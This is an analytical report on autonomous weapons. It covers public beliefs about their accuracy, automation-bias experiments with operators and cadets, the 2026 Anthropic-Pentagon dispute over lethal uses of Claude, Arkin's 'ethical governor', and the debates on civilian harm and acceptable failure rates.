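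People who worry about AI don't necessarily think it is weak. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. But some common fears depend on AI working well. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared people would lose their jobs to AI, and AI would have to be useful to replace workers on a large scale.

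The evidence is mixed on whether people overestimate how independently machines act. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of survey research, concludes that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms. Someone who pictures a drone as a soldier with a mind of its own may overlook the people who chose its search area and confidence threshold. For example, headlines about the Kargu-2 in Libya treated an ambiguous paragraph as proof of the first killing by an autonomous machine. Many people also make the reverse mistake, wrongly believing that American policy requires a person to approve every shot. The available surveys don't measure which mistake is more common.

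At least one study has directly measured how accurate the public believes weapons are. Rosendorf and his colleagues described the village attack to another 300 Americans, without giving them any error rates, and asked them to guess the risk of misidentification. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who rated the autonomous drone as less risky were more likely to prefer it.

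We can't check these guesses because the drones were imaginary. In the Maven comparison, the software was wrong about 40% of the time and the analysts 16%, but that task was different and probably easier. Still, people who expect a machine to be wrong more often than right are not obviously overestimating it, and if anything they may have been too pessimistic about both drones. The sample was small and came from an online panel, but it is better evidence of what people believe about military uses than any general survey on AI.

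Jungherr and his co-authors found that people who saw AI as good for society were much more supportive of its military use, including the system that kills without human intervention. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. It is plausible that enthusiasm for chatbots leads people to overrate how well AI weapons can identify an enemy, but this is untested. The study's questions about benefits covered economic growth, government planning, election campaigns and threats to humanity, but not AI's accuracy.

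Some people who know the technology well say they don't trust it to choose targets. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for the Air Force Times article said an operator makes the final decision to strike, and one, Aero Center, said this was to protect civilians. Companies have an interest in sounding responsible, and a drone with terminal guidance can finish an attack after its operator has lost contact. But a company that believed its software was nearly infallible would have a strong commercial reason to say so.

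The best evidence of too much trust concerns the Patriot crews of 2003, who may have differed from the public partly because of what they had seen. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human. Later experiments have not always found this aversion, but where it exists, it depends on people noticing the mistakes. A Patriot crew could train for months and hardly ever see a false alarm, and an officer working through a list of buildings may never learn which approved targets were wrong.

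## How does overestimation affect decisions to field and fire?

Many people make decisions about a weapon before it fires. Legislators fund it, officials choose it over rival designs, commanders decide where to use it and on what settings, and operators accept or question what it shows them. Any of these people can trust it too much, though for different reasons. The evidence about operators is much better than the evidence about the others.

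### Voters and legislators

Voters and most legislators never see a weapon's test data. They hear a summary, usually from people who built the weapon, bought it or command it. In the experiment about a Nigerian village, Americans favoured the autonomous drone more when they read that it made fewer mistakes, so a false summary could presumably have the same effect. Nobody has traced such an effect to a vote on an autonomous weapon.

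The closest real case is the Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War. That February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon's Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. Later that year Congress set a goal of deploying a defence against long-range missiles by 1996, and raised yearly spending on missile defence from about $2.9 billion to about $4.1 billion. The following spring an army general explained to a House subcommittee that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. In September 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements.

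The army had not collected the data the auditors needed to determine whether the other 91% had failed. Congress also had other reasons to pay for missile defence, including the Scud attacks. But the correction to the figure came a year too late to affect the vote.

### Buyers and missing test conditions

Buyers get more data than voters do, but the supplier often chooses the test. Suppose a company tests its software on 1,000 photographs taken in clear weather, half of military vehicles and half of civilian ones. The software labels 95% of each kind correctly, so the company can truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. In the earlier example of an area with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, the same software would find 19 of them but also mark 49 civilian vehicles as military, so only 28% of the vehicles it marked as military would be military. A program that labelled every vehicle there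 as civilian would be 98% accurate without finding any of the military ones.

This calculation assumes that error rates in the field match those in the test, but error rates can rise when conditions change, as they did in the Air Force test. To compare two products, a buyer therefore needs to know what share of the test objects were targets, how often the software mistook other objects for targets, and the sensor, terrain and weather in the test.

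Drones can fail in combat when their makers have not anticipated the conditions there, as American companies learned in Ukraine. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2024 that most small drones from American start-ups had failed to perform in combat there, and that American drones often fell short of their advertised range. Company executives said they had not anticipated the electronic warfare. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, admitted that his company's earlier model had not been very successful at the front.

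Those drones mostly failed at flying and staying in contact, which soldiers notice at once. A buyer may take far longer to discover that a drone that flies well is hitting the wrong lorries.

### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 a supplier told the Pentagon that its own product was not good enough for a particular use, a reversal of the usual roles. Anthropic's terms let the armed forces use its model Claude for national security work but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already issued his "any lawful use" order, gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune,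 2026).

Anthropic said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. It said the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.

A supplier that risks a contract by admitting a weakness is more believable than one that boasts. But Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect, and it published no error rates with its statement. Its judgment applied to the models it had in February, and it has released much stronger ones since. The public therefore has no measurement of how often Claude, then or now, would misidentify a target.

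Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the government had relied on more than one law.

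The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation before her. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim." On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law, ruling two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

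Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

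The government's best argument is that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a tool the armed forces rely on. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the president's agenda. A commander can't stop during a war to negotiate over what a contract covers. A further argument is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they use force.

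This is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Unpredictability is also a reason to keep such tools from choosing targets, as Anthropic had argued.

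Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon. Anthropic knows its model best, and the Pentagon knows the missions and the enemy. They could have combined this knowledge by designing a test together, and the research Anthropic had offered to do might have led to one.

### Commanders

If a commander trusts a system too much, a default setting, a deadline or an order can pass the mistake to every operator below. The army passed on such a mistake when it made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not a biased operator.

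They apply a similar distinction to Lavender, the Israeli system that rated people in Gaza. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. This remains disputed, because the officers who reported 20-second checks were describing their own work. Both accounts could also be true, since a commander who accepts a low confidence level has little reason to give officers more time.

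In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to find out what makes senior officers trust AI. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled weapon or tool used in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

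| Feature described to the officers | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Shared control between people and the machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

These officers were selective about when they trusted machines. Civilian deaths lowered their trust more than any other feature, and full autonomy lowered it further when the purpose was a strike. One officer wanted precision above 95% before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

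In the survey, though, the stated precision was true by definition, whereas a real commander gets the figure from a supplier or a test report. An officer who sensibly puts more trust in precise systems will also put more trust in a system whose precision is overstated, unless somebody has checked the figure. The survey also measured attitudes in a classroom, without the fatigue and fear of a crisis.

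### Operators

Operators see individual cases, so they could in principle catch a machine's mistakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how well people catch such mistakes when the machine's advice is worthless.

Participants imagined controlling an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random. Participants weren't told this, though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. They had seen pictures of children and of the damage from drone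 strikes, and most reported taking the task seriously.

| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed with participants only half the time, and when it agreed, they nearly always kept their answers. Accuracy over all the rounds therefore fell by roughly half the drop shown in the table, or about 9 points for the students and 12 for the online group. That is still a large loss from advice that contained no information. Participants' confidence also rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them.

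Participants may have reasoned well but overestimated the machine. Suppose someone is 55% sure of an answer and thinks the machine is right 70% of the time. If their errors and the machine's are unrelated, then by their own estimates the machine is right about 66% of the time when the two disagree, so changing the answer makes sense. The online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often.

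A human face made little difference to how often people changed their identifications. They did so in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain device that showed its verdict in a text box. In both experiments, people were also more willing to abandon an "enemy" answer than a "civilian" one, so bad advice more easily overturned judgments that favoured attack.

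Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to real military work and a much larger sample. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

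They changed their first answer in 23% of those rounds, a figure that includes rounds in which the advice matched that answer. Holbrook's much higher figures exclude such rounds. With them included, Holbrook's participants changed their minds in about 30% and 35% of rounds, which is closer to 23%.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. On an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance of switching was 20% at the bottom, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The differences are modest, and following advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. But among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about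 AI were better at telling good advice from bad.

None of these participants was a trained crew member. Experiments with civilians can show that people will give up a correct judgment for a machine they know little about, but not how often a particular crew would do so. A crew has practised with its own system and may have other sensors to consult. It may also be exhausted, frightened and under orders to engage early, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to do. Holbrook and his colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and want someone to repeat the work with experts.

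In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%, counting rounds where the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

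Military education may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, may differ from other students in ways the survey didn't measure, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also more sceptical of AI to begin with. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while civilians who agreed clearly outnumbered those who disagreed.

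Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgment. It usually would be outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Officers who learn to trust tested systems are therefore well protected against an untested one, but a bad test can mislead them more than it does others.

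### Trusting machines too little

People can also keep a safer system out of use because they underrate it. The clearest military example is a system that briefly takes over a fighter jet to stop it hitting the ground. American engineers began testing it in the 1980s, but the US Air Force put it into its F-16s only in 2014. The delay was partly due to cost, but pilots also feared that the computer would take control at the wrong moment. The Air Force has since credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

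The West Point study probably greatly overstates how common such distrust is, including among people who avoid the opposite mistake. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. The number of rounds in the analysis is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice. The study is therefore better evidence on overtrust than on undertrust.

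Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an airliner, as a case of people overriding a machine that was right. The example only partly fits, because the ship's display made the correct data hard to read.

Exaggerated fear causes a different problem when it shapes the law. If people picture an autonomous weapon as a machine that nobody can switch off, they may be satisfied with a ban as narrow as the one China endorsed in 2018. Campaigners who focus on that imaginary machine and underestimate the danger of ordinary ones, such as a drone that mistakes lorries for launchers, could win a treaty that has no effect.

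### What could correct the errors

The easiest remedy is to attach the test conditions to every accuracy figure. Buyers could refuse to consider a figure unless the supplier states the sensor, the viewing angles, the weather, the share of real targets in the test and the rate of false positives. Armed forces can legitimately object to publishing all of this, because an enemy who knows that a drone fails in snow will attack in snow. They could give the full details to legislators and commanders in secret, and publish enough for voters to know whether anyone has tested the weapon in conditions like those it is meant for.

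Disclosure doesn't help if the supplier ran an easy test. Independent testers can choose conditions that the supplier would have avoided, and employ people to try to fool the system. They need their own budget, the power to delay a purchase, and data from the field. The auditors who examined Patriot in 1992 were independent, but they couldn't settle how well it had worked because nobody had recorded enough data during the war.

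Independent checks can also create misplaced trust. In Lushenko's survey, which varied precision separately, officers trusted a system more if it was subject to international regulation. Horowitz and Kahn found that the words "extensive testing" made people slightly more likely to follow AI advice, whether or not the advice was right. A certificate should therefore name the conditions it covers and lapse when the software or the place of use changes.

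The most promising remedy for operators is to let them see the machine fail. In a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera report that people make more overreliance errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Users of a good system thus learn to stop checking it. Instructors can counter this by inserting known failures into exercises, such as a false missile track or a civilian lorry with a high score. Too many failures may lead crews to ignore correct warnings, so trainees should also learn how often each failure happens in practice.

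Holbrook and his colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such methods reduced overreliance in an experiment about planning healthy meals. But their own results give some reason to doubt that time to deliberate is enough, because their participants had already committed to an answer, with no time limit, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. An operator probably also needs new information, such as a reading from a second sensor or a record of the system's past mistakes in similar conditions.

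A register of incidents, like the one the Senate committee proposed, could supply that record. It would reach every group, since legislators could read summaries of it and instructors could build exercises from it. But it would depend on people noticing mistakes and being willing to report them. American civil aviation encourages reporting by letting pilots report errors confidentially and with some protection from punishment. Noticing mistakes is harder in war, where the wreckage of a misidentified lorry often lies behind enemy lines. Armed forces could inspect the sites of a random sample of strikes wherever they can reach them, including strikes that nobody has questioned.

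## Would autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than soldiers do?

An army that knew exactly how often a machine picked the wrong target would still have to compare it with soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake, out of fear and sometimes on purpose. If machines killed civilians less often, concern for civilians would be a reason to use them.

### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It has four steps:

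1. Soldiers break the laws of war, often because they are afraid, exhausted, angry or grieving for a comrade, and training has not stopped them.
2. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when an identification is uncertain, even if the enemy then destroys it.
3. A machine can have better sensors than a soldier and combine their data faster. It also need not twist new evidence to fit what it expects, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done.
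4. Machines will therefore be able to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Once they can, using them will save civilian lives, even if they still make mistakes.

The second step is the most persuasive, and the threshold formula shows why. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores a signal to stop. If stopping a bomber would save three soldiers, and we count that as three times as good as killing an innocent driver is bad, the soldiers should fire once the probability of a bomb exceeds 0.25. If stopping the bomber would save only a robot, and we count that as a hundredth as good as killing an innocent driver is bad, the threshold rises to 0.99.

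But a robot that a distant operator controls has the same advantage, so this is an argument for keeping soldiers out of danger rather than for autonomy. People who are out of danger also still make mistakes. Arkin cites reports from 2010 that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. The advantage also depends on commanders being willing to lose the robot. An American rule exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from senior review, which suggests that commanders may not be willing.

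### The survey of troops in Iraq

To show how far soldiers fall short, Arkin relied on an anonymous survey that the US Army carried out in Iraq in the late summer and autumn of 2006. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*).

| Answer, as Arkin reports it | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
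| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

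These answers are alarming, but the findings Arkin lists don't include how often troops shot civilians, which his argument depends on. Much of the abuse they describe happens when soldiers search houses or stop people in the street, and a machine that hunts rocket launchers would not replace those soldiers. The sample also wasn't typical of the army. A news story reproduced in the Crooks and Liars blog post *Lapses Found in Battlefield Ethics* (2007) quotes officials as saying they chose the units with the most combat.

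Soldiers can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) examined a brigade in Iraq whose leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing film clips with their troops, including a village search from *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed said they had needlessly damaged property, compared with 5.0% three months after it. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

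The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just heard the right answers may have been less willing to admit to wrong ones. Even so, an hour of training is far cheaper than a new class of weapon, and a fair comparison would be between autonomous weapons and soldiers who have had that training.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's group also designed software to make a machine obey the law. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and it checks each proposal in turn:

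1. Is the identification certain enough? People set the threshold before the mission. Below it, the machine may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
2. Does any prohibition apply, such as the ban on attacking hospitals? If so, the software blocks the shot.
3. Do the machine's orders require it to attack this kind of target? If not, it carries on with its mission.
4. Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? People rate the target's importance from 1 to 5, and a table gives the most harm allowed at each rating. The software tries the most effective weapon first, looks for the release point that would do least harm, and turns to a weaker weapon only if the harm would still exceed the limit.

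The group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery, which it treated as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

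In both scenarios the simulation assumed that the drone had already identified the enemy correctly. A governor can block an attack on a hospital only if its data identify the building as a hospital. At Minab, the database apparently still listed the school as part of a base, so a governor would have had no basis for blocking the attack. Arkin lists better recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it wasn't clear whether or when the Pentagon would use the system.

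### The case since Arkin

Governments have made a broader version of the argument. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, lists five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians. Munitions could disable themselves when they are no longer needed. Software could help commanders notice civilians and predict the effects of an attack. Weapons could find and hit targets more accurately. Robots scouting ahead of a patrol could reduce the need for hasty fire in self-defence by giving soldiers under attack more time to work out who is shooting.

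Most of these benefits don't require a machine to choose the target. The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years of American bombing until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. People had chosen the bridge as a target, and the laser guidance only improved the aim. The CBU-105, a cluster bomb whose parts each search for an armoured vehicle instead of scattering over the whole area, is a better example of the benefits of autonomy.

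In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, the ethicist Nathan Wood goes further and argues that the law will sometimes require an autonomous weapon. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but it would probably also kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Wood reasons that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that attackers must then use the drone because they have to minimise harm to civilians.

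One could object that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, while the drone aims at her. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, and that a drone can't itself break the law because it only carries out a process. This may settle the legal question, and a cleaner has good reason to prefer the weapon less likely to kill her. But the case for the drone depends on the bomb being the only alternative. If soldiers could raid the building, or an operator could fly the same drone and tell a mop from a rifle, the autonomous version might be the worse choice.

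### Intent and proportion

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey rejected Arkin's optimism. He argued that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians because they lacked good enough sensors and vision software, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) likewise concluded that fully autonomous robots would be unable to meet the standards of the laws of war.

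Two of Sharkey's three points have weakened. He thought even limited visual discrimination in narrow conditions might take up to fifty years, but automatic target recognition is now routine in Ukraine. Machine learning also works from labelled examples, so nobody has to write out the definition. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had warned against basing a ban on the limits of current technology for this reason.

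Common sense is harder to replace, because a person's legal status can depend on what they intend. Wood replies that the law requires less judgement of intent than critics suppose. A soldier must surrender clearly, for instance by dropping his weapon and raising his hands, and software can recognise that. Against fighters without uniforms, a machine could treat everyone as a civilian until they shoot or take aim.

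This works better for people who are surrendering than for the wounded, since an unconscious man can't signal anything. Wood accepts that the machine would also have to spare a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone, because their actions look innocent. A machine that cautious might well kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. But it would also let some attackers go, and a commander who kept losing troops to mortar fire would be tempted to make it less cautious.

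Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least harm, and software already helps with this. But near a school with 200 children, even the best choice might kill 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing those children's lives against a military advantage. He thinks an accountable commander with experience of war should make that decision.

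Arkin's governor is consistent with Sharkey's point. It solves the easy problem and relies on people to answer the hard one by rating the target and filling in the table. Sharkey's objection is strongest against a machine that would set the rating itself.

### Making the judgment beforehand

Defenders can therefore answer that people should make the hard judgment before launch and confine the weapon to places where that judgment will stay valid. For example, a commander can decide that any rocket launcher in an empty desert square is worth destroying during the next half hour, so the drone only has to recognise launchers. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow, a leading critic, thinks such weapons are unlikely to be ethical against infantry or insurgents in cities for the foreseeable future, but accepts that the objections based on discrimination don't rule out constrained uses against certain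 targets.

A human judgment made before a weapon is activated may not protect civilians if circumstances change faster than anyone can revise it. Landmines are the extreme case. Someone who lays a mine on a military track may judge correctly that only soldiers use the track, but the mine will still be there when farmers return. In a statement reproduced by the ICRC, the campaign group Article 36 argues that autonomous weapons share this feature, because both respond with force to a signal, such as the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. The judgment is less likely to go out of date during half an hour in a desert than in a town, where a bus can arrive within a minute.

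Confining the weapon also weakens Arkin's argument. In an empty desert, even a very good machine can do little better than soldiers, because there are hardly any civilians to save. To save the most civilians, it would have to work in towns, where soldiers now harm the most civilians and where advance judgment is least reliable. A defender of the confined weapon can fairly claim that it is no worse than a soldier, but needs much more evidence to claim that it will save many lives.

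### Better than which soldier?

Suppose, using invented figures, that the average crew in some area picks a wrong target in 10% of its attacks and an autonomous drone does so in 4%. The best crews might do so in 2%, and an average crew with the drone's cameras and software in 3%. The drone would then pick wrong targets less often than the average crew, but more often than the best crews or an average crew with the same equipment.

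*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) judges autonomous weapons against the average performance of systems with a person in the loop, such as piloted drones. This standard is harder to meet than that of a frightened infantryman, because a drone's pilot is also safe and has good cameras. But using the average would let an army replace its best crews with weapons that perform worse than they do.

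The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so the better baseline is the least harmful option that could do the same job at that moment. Often this will be the same drone with an operator who confirms each target. If jamming rules that out, or a missile arrives too fast for it, the autonomous drone only has to do better than the remaining options, which might be a bomb or no attack at all.

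*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) adds that nobody can compare a machine's reliability directly with a human's, because people decide where and how to use the machine. It instead proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. An army that sends a reliable drone into the wrong town could harm more civilians than an army with less reliable drones and careful officers.

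### More accurate, more deaths

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because the number of attacks may change as well.

| | Attacks | Wrong targets per 100 attacks | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Drones, same number of right targets | 94 | 4 | 90 | 4 |
| Drones, five times as many attacks | 500 | 4 | 480 | 20 |

If the army attacks only until it has hit 90 right targets, the drones hit 6 fewer wrong targets than the crews did. But drones are cheap and need few people, so the army may attack far more often. If it makes more than two and a half times as many attacks as before, the drones hit more wrong targets than the crews did.

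The United States expects autonomous weapons to harm fewer civilians, because an accurate weapon needs fewer shots to achieve the same result. That is right if the list of targets stays the same. Sharkey argues in *Automating warfare* that an "illusion of accuracy" had already led to drone strikes over a wider area. In Gaza, software greatly increased the number of targets that the Israeli military found, which suggests how far a list can grow.

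Extra attacks might still save lives overall if they shortened the war, or if the army would otherwise have had to destroy those 390 additional targets later with worse weapons. An error rate isn't enough to determine whether they would, so the claim that machines save lives also depends on a forecast of how armies will use them.

### A tolerable failure rate

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015) propose treating autonomous weapons as engineers treat bridges. No bridge is perfectly safe, so regulators decide how reliable a bridge must be, for example that it must carry vehicles of up to five tons. They weigh the consequences of failure against the expense of making the bridge stronger. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, the builders may have done nothing wrong.

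Simpson and Müller think a weapon's "tolerance level" could work like a drug safety standard, and might allow the weapon to attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, a single case doesn't show whether it meets the standard, so regulators have to count cases among many patients. Simpson and Müller would also require that a force with robots pose less risk to the enemy's civilians than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

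Simpson and Müller consider the objection that the robots are unfair because they make one side's soldiers safe while exposing the other side's civilians to a new danger they never agreed to. They reply that the right comparison is with a war fought by people, not with peace. A dam creates a new danger for the villagers below it, but they still gain if it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents. Similarly, civilians benefit as long as their risk falls, even if the soldiers benefit more.

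This is stricter than Arkin's test because it considers who bears the risk as well as the total number of deaths. In an example they discuss, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. Halving everyone's risk would reduce that to 20. Another policy would reduce it to 11, but would raise the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. They reject the second policy because it increases the risk to some people for the benefit of others.

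That principle creates a problem for their own suggestion that robots could hunt the gun-carrying pick-up trucks of Islamic State in Syria. Suppose soldiers would kill 10 of the 10,000 civilians in a valley, with the risk spread evenly, while robots would kill only 5, all of them among the 500 who drive pick-ups. Deaths would fall by half, but the drivers' risk would rise tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. To satisfy the principle, regulators would have to check the risk to each group of civilians who resemble a target, as well as the average risk.

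The number of attacks is a further difficulty. Simpson and Müller's first condition covers the whole risk that a force creates, so it would rule out the 500 drone attacks if the extra wrong targets meant more civilian deaths. But regulators would license a model of weapon, as they license a drug, and a limit of 4 wrong targets in 100 attacks does not restrict how many attacks an army makes. A workable licence would need a cap on use or a review of total harm.

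Regulators also need evidence, which is scarcer in war than in engineering or medicine. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 attacks in a row without a mistake, in conditions like those of the war. Enemies also study weapons for weaknesses, so a weapon may make more mistakes in war than it did in tests. And armies rarely know how many civilians their own soldiers kill by mistake, so the figure that autonomous weapons have to beat is uncertain too.

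These problems make the proposal harder to apply, but supporters of a ban face some of them too, because they also need to know whether a ban would leave civilians safer. The proposal is most practical where Simpson and Müller first apply it, in air combat, under water and on nearly uninhabited land. Elsewhere, much depends on who sets the maximum failure rate. A government that licenses a weapon answers to its own voters and not to the foreign civilians at risk, whereas a bridge inspector answers to the public that crosses the bridge. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account if they use these robots in ways that break the laws of war, but the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks set no maximum failure rate.

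## Who is responsible for a machine's killing, and does it violate human dignity?

Better software would not remove some critics' objections to autonomous weapons. These critics would forbid even a weapon that stayed within the failure rate its regulators had set. They argue that nobody could justly be held responsible for the people it killed wrongly, or that a machine should never choose whom to kill, even if it chooses correctly.

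### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

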